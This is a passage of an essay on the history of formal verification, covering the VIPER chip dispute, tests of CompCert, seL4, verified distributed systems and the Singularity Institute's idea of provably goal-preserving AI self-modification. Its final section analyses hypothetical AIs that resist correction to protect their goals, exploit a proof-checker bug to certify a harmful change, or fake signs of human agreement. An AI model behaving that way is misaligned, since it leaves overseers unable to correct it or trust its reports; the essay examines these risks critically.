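Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge worked on the upper levels under contract. NASA later commissioned two American researchers, Brock and Hunt, to review the whole project. The table shows the findings of their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991).

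| Levels compared | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major-state | Hand proof by Cullyer, then machine-checked proof by Cohn | Complete, after Cohn corrected the major-state description |
| Top and block | Machine-checked analysis by Cohn | Unfinished |
| Block and gate | Simulation by RSRE with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

Cohn's finished proof, described in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987), took six months and more than a million steps of inference. It showed that Cullyer's hand proof was wrong. In the major-state description, the chip checked whether the previous instruction was legal, when it should have checked the one it had just fetched. This is good evidence for checking proofs by machine. But the proof established little about the chip. The same unexamined expression stood for the arithmetic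 unit at both levels of description, so the proof would have succeeded even if the unit couldn't add.

The block level was harder. RSRE had supplied part of the description as a drawing, and Cohn had to guess at some of it when translating it into logic. In the first attempt, Cohn swapped the names of two lines, deduced plausible results from the mistake, and noticed it only late. Cohn then worked out what the block-level design does for every instruction, but did not finish proving that this matches the top level. For addition, the top level keeps the last 32 bits of a 34-bit result, while the block level keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit result. These are probably equivalent, but the proof needed theorems about strings of bits that nobody had yet developed for Cohn's theorem prover, and money was short.

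For the lowest levels, RSRE used a method called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one simulation with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two. Enough of these savings make it possible to cover every possible input to a small circuit, which is as good as a proof. The method found mistakes that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit was too large for it, so RSRE checked the unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

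### What a complete proof would still have missed

Even if Cohn and RSRE had finished the proof, it would not have covered some of VIPER's safety features. The top-level description left out resets by an operator and stops caused by the memory failing to respond. Cohn (1989) pointed out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that a fully verified design could therefore still reset incorrectly.

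VIPER's top-level description had a similar gap in its arithmetic. It defined addition as an operation on bits and did not define negative numbers. With four-bit numbers, for example, adding 0001 to 0111 gives 1000. This is the right answer, 8, if the bits stand for ordinary positive numbers, but in the usual binary notation for negative numbers it means −8, and the chip should report an overflow. Brock and Hunt concluded that a programmer could not use the description to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed numbers correctly.

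The proofs also had little connection to the chips that people could buy. Manufacturers were already making VIPER chips when Cohn began the major-state proof, and had finished and advertised them by the time Cohn started on the block level. The manufacturers and Cohn seem to have worked from different design documents. The mistakes that Cohn found in the descriptions never appeared in the chips, so the descriptions might also have lacked a mistake that was in the chips. Cohn guessed that this sort of design proof contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems, compared with matters such as staff training and mechanical parts.

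Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Hunt was not a neutral judge, because he had designed a rival processor for verification, but Cohn, who worked on the VIPER project, had already reached much the same conclusion. The successor to Hunt's processor, the FM8502, had machine-checked proofs from the gates up to the instructions, and these covered resets and slow memory. It showed that the part of the verification missing from VIPER was possible, although nobody had yet translated the FM8502's design into a language that chip manufacturers used.

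Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote a foreword to the NASA report. Citing Fetzer, he accepted that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device. This concession did not answer the main criticism, that RSRE had not proved that the gate-level design on paper matched the top-level description.

### The lawsuit

RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, had described VIPER as having "a proven correct design". Charter Technologies, a company in Worcester with a licence to develop software for the chip, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. An article about a computer built around VIPER made the more precise claim that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform". Cohn thought the claim about the chip might just be loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. The claim about the gates was worse, because such a proof was possible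 and, as far as Cohn knew, did not exist. Cohn warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took these statements to mean that the design could not fail.

In May 1988 RSRE received a report from Cohn containing this warning. Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), a mailing-list post, forwarded a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that by July 1990 Teknis was threatening to sue both Charter and the Ministry. Teknis was an Australian company building a $12 million railway signalling system around VIPER. The Ministry replied that the question was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. Cullyer, who had left for a university post, had told the NASA reviewers that he agreed with their draft conclusions.

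In January 1991 Charter sued the Ministry for negligent misrepresentation. RISKS Digest (1991), an online newsletter, reprinted a report on the case from *The Independent*. Charter alleged that nobody had proved the design correct and that the company had wasted money, staff and time on it. The Ministry denied this, and Charter had to put up £75,000 as security for the Ministry's legal costs. The company stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on it. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the company's losses on VIPER and on the Ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts.

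In *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*, MacKenzie recalls that he and colleagues predicted in 1987 that people would go to court over the nature of mathematical proof. They thought that once customers demanded proofs for systems on which lives depended, people would have to negotiate what counted as a proof. He also predicted later lawsuits about the internal structure of formal proofs. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) took the affair as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguished two main conceptions of proof: formal proof, which has the authority of logic behind it, and rigorous argument, which has the authority of mathematics.

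This distinction explains part of the dispute. A logician would not count 6,000 simulations as a formal proof, but a mathematician might accept a complete check of all the cases as a rigorous argument. RSRE would still have had to show that its list of cases was complete, and it had not. VIPER therefore met neither standard, and a judge could have said so without choosing between them.

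## Verified compilers and kernels, and what testing found in them

In the 1970s, researchers warned that unreliable programs would cause disasters and limit how large software could grow. Tony Hoare, whose 1969 paper had given Fetzer his target, conceded in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that the problem had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted", although programmers had proved almost none of the software in use to be correct. He cited a count by MacKenzie in which software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers updated thousands of times a year.

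Hoare gave the credit to practices familiar to other engineers: reviews at every stage, severe testing, repairs to products already in use, and over-engineering. Some systems, for example, ran extra programs that searched their tables for implausible records and reset those records to safe values. In one kind of system, this increased the average time between crashes from hours to months.

Repairs work surprisingly well given how many bugs remain. Hoare's explanation was that most bugs hardly ever cause a failure. Suppose programmers find a hundred new errors a year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years. The program then contains about half a million such errors, and at a hundred fixes a year, reducing the error rate by a fifth would take a thousand years. Users rarely notice these errors because they all use the program in much the same ways. The estimate is crude, as Hoare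 said, and it assumes that people run into bugs by accident, whereas an attacker looks for rare bugs and may need only one.

Hoare still thought that the theory had been worth the effort. By studying which programs were easiest to prove correct, researchers had found good reasons to avoid jumps in code, to declare what kind of data each variable holds, and to hide the inner workings of one part of a program from the rest. Programmers adopted these practices without proving anything, and their software improved. Hoare recommended proof itself for the most critical parts of large systems, such as the code that coordinates simultaneous tasks, where tests can miss an error for years.

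### Random tests of a verified compiler

Xavier Leroy's team at Inria, a French research institute, built CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of the programming language C. A machine-checked proof shows that the code it produces behaves as the original program should, provided the program follows the rules of C. In the version that testers first examined, the proof did not cover part of the front end, which reads the program's text and converts it into an internal form.

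In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to write programs with only one correct answer, which was hard because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined meaning and 52 where a compiler may choose between meanings.

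In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. A version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 was treated as greater than 255.

CompCert also had bugs. Six of them, all in the unverified part of the front end, made it silently produce wrong code. In one case, the compiled code treated −1 as larger than 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert produced instructions containing −44,432, which is too large to fit. The next program in the chain rejected them, so no harm was done. This is a clear case of the model gap, since the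 proof was valid but relied on an incorrect model of the processor.

The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rewrites code to make it faster, but they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the latest development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors with Csmith, even after about six years of processor time.

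CompCert perhaps did well partly because it was simpler than GCC or LLVM. That can't be the whole explanation, because Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off. Csmith also had blind spots, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. Still, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained in 1979 that there was no objective evidence for verification, and this was good evidence, obtained by testing, the method they preferred. The result later appeared on Lipton's blog, in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

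### The price of seL4

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a correctness proof for seL4, a kernel kept small by leaving jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code. The proof, written by people and checked by a machine, is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

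The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel, a more detailed version adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code that runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows. VIPER's designers had wanted a similar chain of proofs but never finished it.

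Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which were far more complicated than the one in Hoare's division program. A simple one is that the idle thread, which runs when the kernel has nothing else to do, is always marked as idle. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant, which is why the proof took so much longer than the code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein (2014) put the total cost at $362 per line of code and estimated that building a similar kernel again would cost $127 per line.

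Before the team began the final stage of the proof, students had used the seL4 kernel in projects and programmers had started adapting it to another processor. They found 16 defects in the C code. The proof then uncovered another 144, mostly typing mistakes and misreadings of the specification, though many of them could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. These results show how many simple mistakes can survive ordinary use, but they don't show how proof compares with intensive testing, because nobody had tested seL4 as hard as Yang and colleagues tested compilers.

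The abstract specification of seL4 is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts. Joshua Turner's 1979 objection that a specification would be as long as its program therefore does not hold for seL4. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the specification can still fail to describe what users want.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, start-up code and cache management were all correct. The team later used automatic tools to prove that the machine code matches the C, so on some processors the proof no longer depends on the compiler. Most of the other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that devices able to write directly to memory must not misbehave, and that the proof of confidentiality does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.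 It also concedes Fetzer's main point, that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

Updating the proof has taken much more work for some changes than for others. The figures below, from Klein, give that work as the time it would take one person.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new request that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
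| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 year |

The reply permissions were a small addition, but they broke invariants that much of the proof depended on, including the proofs of parts that had not changed. Maurer had argued in 1979 that a careful change leaves the proofs of all the unchanged parts intact, which was roughly true of the optimisations but badly wrong about the reply permissions.

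According to the seL4 project's own website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. The project also reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every change, partly to check whether the specification matches what they meant, and so have avoided the overconfidence that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called the Titanic effect.

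### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers work together, often by keeping copies of the same data. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when messages get lost or machines crash, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report that they searched three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

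Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Verdi, for instance, periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. Verdi could also crash when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The failing function came from verified code, but it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not cover.

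Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the first message it recognised, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then reported that the program had passed. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, and in that state the tools would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The verifier's logical core did not cause these failures.

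The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet removes duplicate requests so that the system does not act twice on a message the network delivers twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The case illustrates the specification gap, because a user whose bank transfer went through twice would probably consider it a bug.

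None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems had many more features and users. But protocols are where experienced programmers make mistakes, so the absence of protocol bugs is impressive. The researchers also built tests aimed mainly at the borders between verified and unverified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

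### Hackers against a helicopter

Hoare thought people could mostly live with accidental bugs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried verification against deliberate attacks in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Kathleen Fisher, who set up the programme, told Big Think that it ran for four and a half years and produced vehicle software with proofs that parts of it were functionally correct and that certain kinds of bug were absent.

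At the start of the programme, a team of professional attackers easily took over a small quadcopter. Eighteen months later, they had six weeks and the full source code to attack a rebuilt version, and they failed. The programme then moved on to the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter. According to DARPA, the attackers tried to hack it in flight with two test pilots aboard and failed again, and the pilots could not tell its software from the ordinary version. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes later work on ground vehicles, including a robot and a heavy truck, in which seL4-based software replaced existing systems or worked alongside them.

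These results are encouraging, but a failed attack is only a test, and a better attacker might have succeeded. DARPA was also reporting on its own programme. The engineers did more than add proofs. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares the approach to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and part of the added security came from a design in which a kernel keeps the components apart. It is hard to say how much the proofs contributed, although without the proof of the kernel there would be less reason to trust that separation.

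The proofs did not show that the helicopter would fly safely. Proving that, like proving McCarthy's landings safe, would require a theory of aircraft, pilots and weather. Engineers can write down the much simpler requirement that an attacker in one component cannot take over another.

### What Cryspen tells its users

Cryptographic code suits verification well because standards already define the correct output mathematically. Cryspen, a company that maintains verified cryptographic libraries, set out its guarantees in February 2026. Bhargavan (2026) warned in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs.

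One of the libraries, HACL*, is part of the Firefox browser and Linux. Its tools turn 245,000 lines of verified source into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C, a little over 1 per cent of the total. In nine years, developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles the different orders in which computers store the bytes of a number.

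Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, mixes verified and unverified modules. Its recent bugs included one in a wrapper around HACL* and one that Bhargavan introduced in a fallback for certain processors. As of February 2026, nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

Users of either library still have to trust the verification tools, the compilers and the system's own libraries. Cryspen also does not prove that the compiled program keeps secrets from someone who measures its running time. Programmers write the code so that its timing does not depend on the secret key, but an optimizing compiler can undo this without changing the program's output. Cryspen reruns the proofs whenever someone changes the code, and documents which modules they cover.

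### Which predictions failed

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong that no realistic program would ever be verified and that large proofs could not be built from smaller ones. In 2010 De Millo and Lipton retreated to a narrower claim, that people could not write workable proofs of real systems. But people had already written the seL4 proof by hand, finishing it in 2009. The claim is defensible only if it refers to proofs that people must also check by hand, which almost nobody was proposing by then.

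The 1979 critics were right about specifications. Developers found mistakes in HACL*'s specifications, and experts disagreed about whether IronFleet's was complete. The critics were also right that most software would go without proof, although the main reason was cost rather than a lack of interested readers.

Fetzer's point about physical machines still holds, but it turned out to be a poor reason to give up on verification. The missing PowerPC limit and Verdi's memory problem were both differences between a model and a real machine, and people could correct the PowerPC model once they knew about the limit. None of these studies was designed to find broken hardware, so they don't measure how often it causes failures, but they show that verified code had far fewer bugs of the kinds the proofs were meant to exclude.

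The successes came from a small part of computing. Compilers, kernels, protocols and cryptography have fairly stable specifications, and a single mistake in them can affect millions of users, which helps justify the expense. Specialists usually designed the software with the proof in mind. Researchers tried to verify Hyper-V, an existing Microsoft product that lets one computer run several operating systems, but they gave up and demonstrated some of their techniques on a miniature version. At seL4's price of $362 a line, ten million lines of telephone software would have cost more than $3.6 billion, even if the invariants had not become harder to maintain as the system grew.

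## The Singularity Institute and provably correct self-modification

While engineers in Australia were verifying the seL4 kernel, members of an unrelated email list called SL4 were discussing proofs about a program that nobody knew how to write. They expected AI to become far more intelligent than people, perhaps by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky posted there often and later made the same arguments on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

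The list took up reliability early. In a November 2000 thread, *The mathematics of effective perfection*, one member pointed out that engineers can estimate how often a physical system will fail, and might even show that the chance of one error in ten thousand years is 10⁻⁵⁰. The member saw no way to get such numbers for software. In the same thread, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that theories about minds far beyond ours get no feedback from reality, whereas algorithms and proofs can fail.

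### How proof entered the argument

Proof was not yet central in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI. Its detailed table of contents lists injunctions, layered detection of mistakes, a "flight recorder" and emergency measures titled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", but has no heading for formal proof. Yudkowsky did imagine perfect software, which its designers would know to be perfectly reliable, and a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk", but he offered these as ideals to think about before making compromises. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control an AI by force, so its safety would have to come from its own goals.

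Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated a change of mind to late 2002, when he realised that a person could do everything they were supposed to do and nature "was still allowed to kill you". He also realised he had to admit that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI. In May 2003 he told a critic that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", and that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. By June 2006 he had disowned the 2001 design and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do".

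Proof became important between those two messages. In October 2004 Yudkowsky and others on SL4 were already arguing about whether a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program, could justify replacing its own proof checker. In a September 2005 message, Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could by itself prove a processor design correct in the age of the universe, but that engineers could do it by choosing the intermediate steps and letting a machine check them. He valued proof for its reliability over many steps rather than for certainty. The axioms might be inconsistent, but if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". Luke Muehlhauser, later MIRI's executive director, quoted the message in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

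Others on the list took up the idea. In October 2005 Michael Wilson argued that AIs open to formal verification would look more like ordinary software than living things, and would make better use of existing computers. Richard Loosemore, who opposed what he called the "logic" approach, was not persuaded.

The idea reached a wider audience through a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) answered the objection that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to escape any constraint. He replied that an AI able to change its goals need not want to, just as he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. But it might damage its goals by accident. Engineers had used proof to address a similar problem with a chip of 155 million transistors, which they could not repair after selling it. A person chose the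 next lemma, a complex program found a formal proof of it, and a simple program checked the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do all three jobs when it changed its own code. He presented this as "one way" an AI might keep its goals through many changes, but the chapter did not work out the details.

Yudkowsky was less cautious in December 2008, while he was debating the economist Robin Hanson online about how suddenly AI might improve. In a post that MIRI later reprinted in part, he wrote that programmers would need deep insight into intelligence to create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this "the only way I can see" to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI.

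### Ten thousand changes

The case for proof depends on how many times an AI changes its own code. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI may have to make a million such changes in a row without a catastrophe.

If each change has an independent chance p of permanently ruining the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per change, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after 1,000 changes and about 0.0045 per cent, or one in 22,000, after 10,000. The table gives the chance of survival for other cases.

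| Chance of failure at each change | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes | 1,000,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.0045% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, the risk at each one has to be about one in 100 million. Confirming that by testing would take roughly 300 million trials for every change, compared with 3,000 for a risk of one in a thousand. Yudkowsky therefore thought that the average test scores that guide an evolutionary algorithm were no use for judging changes that might be catastrophic. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, imagined an AI that might pass almost any test until an arithmetic overflow raised the value it places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

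The argument applies only to changes the AI makes to its own code. If a plan fails, the AI can learn from the failure and try another, but a change that damages its goals may also remove its reason to fix them. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, to show what people could hope to guarantee. Someone inspecting Deep Blue couldn't tell that it would win, but might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

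The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how large the risk of each change is and whether it stays constant. Yudkowsky later wrote that over a billion changes "any" independent chance of failure adds up to nearly 1. That is too strong, because a chance of one in a trillion adds up to only a tenth of a per cent. The risk might also shrink as the AI gets better at programming. If the first change carries a risk of 0.1 per cent and each later change carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent. The argument therefore shows that the makers of an AI without proofs would need some reason to believe that the risks were tiny or falling fast, not that the AI will almost certainly go wrong. Tests alone would hardly give them that reason.

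### One shared risk

Now suppose the AI makes a change only when a checker has accepted a formal proof that the change preserves its goals. Every proof relies on the same axioms, the same checker and the same model of the chip. If all of these are right, every change is safe. If there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong, the goals have at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving, whether the AI makes ten changes or ten billion. By contrast, an independent 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 changes would leave the goals about 2 chances in 10⁴⁴ of surviving.

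This is what Yudkowsky meant by removing independent sources of failure. The proofs all depend on the same trusted base, so people can put all their effort into checking it before the AI starts. But one mistake there could undermine every proof. A bug like the one in Lean's kernel in July 2026 would let the AI "prove" that a harmful change was safe, and an AI that searches hard for proofs might well find the bug before people do.

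Hardware faults remain independent, since a bit in memory could flip during each change. Yudkowsky and colleagues relied on a chip being an "almost perfectly deterministic" environment. That seems reasonable, because engineers can measure such faults and reduce them by adding spare components. Fetzer's objection about physical machines is much less serious here than it would be for a proof about the AI's effects on the world.

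If an AI's self-modifications are proved correct, the main remaining danger is a wrong specification. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not work as its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. Proofs about self-modification can prevent only technical failure.

Yudkowsky gave a simple example of how a request can differ from what a person wants. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. An AI could perfectly preserve the goal "give Fred box A" and still not help him.

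It might also resist correction. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and that most AIs would protect their goals for the same reason, presumably even if those goals were harmful. In the same paper, they warned that an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, and suggested that an AI should learn what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This would avoid making today's opinions permanent, but somebody would still have to specify what counts as knowing more and thinking well.

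Even the requirement that an AI keep the same goals is hard to state precisely. Suppose one part of the program selects actions to increase the number of happy people and another determines who counts as happy. The AI could leave the first part untouched and still change its goals by rewriting the second. A useful proof would have to cover every part of the code that affects how the AI interprets its goals.

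### What the critics said

Some people thought no such proof was possible, because no method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. Yudkowsky replied that no method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers either, yet engineers build chips that do by choosing designs they can understand. Maurer had made much the same reply about program verification in 1979.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had a more practical objection, which Yudkowsky answered point by point in May 2003. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to build the most powerful AIs and give them goals such as profit or military power, and he thought only public pressure and regulation could prevent this. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could interpret them as it liked. Yudkowsky accepted this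 complaint but dismissed the political danger, arguing that anyone with such "small and mean" aims would lack the understanding to make an AI obey them and would destroy the world by accident.

Yudkowsky's answer is weak if the mathematics succeeds. A proof that an AI preserves its goals works equally well for generous goals and selfish ones, and once somebody publishes the method, a company can use it without having the inventors' wisdom. Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* later made a related objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out humanity's "collective volition", roughly what people would want together if they knew more. Hibbard thought there might be no single answer, because the AI could predict only a range of possible futures.

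The two men also disagreed about learning. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that programmers then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise faces better than people do and would not be fooled. Yudkowsky answered in June 2006 that the AI would not be making a mistake by its own standards, because it is not given the code to check against what the programmers meant: "The AI *is* the code." By then Hibbard had proposed that the AI keep updating its idea of happiness with people's agreement, but Yudkowsky thought this made no relevant difference. Continual updating might well help while people can still correct the AI, but not if the AI could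 produce the signs of agreement itself.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, doubted that the Institute would solve Friendliness in time. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he objected that people who worked on the problem without a concrete design for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would probably miss important things. He also expected the problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness research was AGI research that ruled out unstable designs from the start, not work on a separate module to add later. Legg answered that this made matters worse, because a small group would then be attempting a harder problem than its rivals were, using fewer methods, and would be unlikely to finish first or affect the future.

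Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg that there was no point in reaching AGI sooner unless the outcome would be good. That is a reason for everyone to slow down, but it doesn't make the careful group more likely to reach AGI first. Legg also had a good point about needing a design, since the chip engineers in Yudkowsky's own example knew what a multiplying circuit was before they tried to prove anything about it.

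Goertzel attacked the premise in 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, but he now complained that nobody at the Institute had clearly set out its main argument, so he had to reconstruct it himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in intelligence, and disaster would probably follow. Goertzel accepted that AGI might endanger humanity but saw no good argument that it probably would.

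Anna Salamon of the Institute had argued that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. A draft reply to Goertzel, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, quotes his answer that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one that was roughly human-like, give it goals that looked friendly, and raise it with care. Goertzel was right that the statistics of random minds prove little about minds that people design. But Yudkowsky's worry about Hibbard's smiling faces also applies to Goertzel's friendly-looking goals, and the compounding argument doesn't depend on random minds.

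In *mathematical reasoning*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2005) identified a problem with AIs that start with a hand-written program and replace it only with provable improvements. The first program inevitably makes assumptions about unproved mathematics, and the AI cannot drop an assumption until it has disproved it. For example, the program might rely on a cipher that nobody has broken. Human cryptographers would switch to a different cipher after seeing repeated attacks nearly succeed, but the AI would have to wait for a proof that the cipher was weak. Dai noted that cryptographers rely on informal reasoning all the time, since proving that any cipher is hard to break would require at least a proof that P ≠ NP.

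Dai doubted that even a much more capable AI could settle every question of this kind, citing Gregory Chaitin's view that the usual axioms may leave many natural questions undecided. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody knew how to combine probability with mathematical reasoning and told Dai he was working on it. The gap was serious because a program that acts only on proofs might be safe from one kind of mistake but unable to correct another.

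Dai returned to the subject in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). He found it striking that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written for security, had contained flaws that let attackers in. Such flaws are a reason to doubt that a small institute could write a Friendly AI's code correctly, but also a reason to want proofs, which neither program had.

Joshua Fox gathered several of these doubts in 2013 in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. He pointed out that a future proof of Friendliness might be wrong, as Yudkowsky's own work on uncertainty in mathematics implied. Fox also expected any working AGI to stray far from the theory behind it. He pointed to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which researchers had scaled down only into toy systems. This is a form of the model gap, with a program in place of a physical machine, because a proof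 about an ideal agent does not carry over to a program that approximates it.

Yudkowsky replied that people kept offering him informal safety ideas that they thought had a 40 per cent chance of working and he knew had none. He also said that the aim of Friendly AI was to avoid a separate chance of failure at each of a billion self-modifications, not to achieve perfect safety. This answers the worry that a proof might be wrong, because one risk shared by all the modifications is much better than a billion separate ones. The worry about approximations remains, since each departure from the theory could bring back a risk that the proof was meant to remove.

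### Whether anyone promised a "provably Friendly" AI

By 2013 many people believed that MIRI was trying to prove that an AI would be friendly. Correcting them was one reason Muehlhauser wrote the essay that quotes the 2005 message. He explained that MIRI staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly".

Muehlhauser began with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor large numbers. Cryptographers called such systems "provably secure", but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's definition of security did not cover this, nor did it cover attacks that measure a computer's power consumption. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007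 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature system, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it easily. Its four-page proof contained a mistake that nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could make an AI provably friendly in the strongest sense, since both the specification and the proof might be wrong. He thought friendliness would be harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. He did not expect people to verify a whole AGI, but suggested that they might verify just its top layer of control.

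The essay also contains a slogan that conflicts with this caution: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." A reader who remembered only that sentence would think MIRI intended to prove an AI correct.

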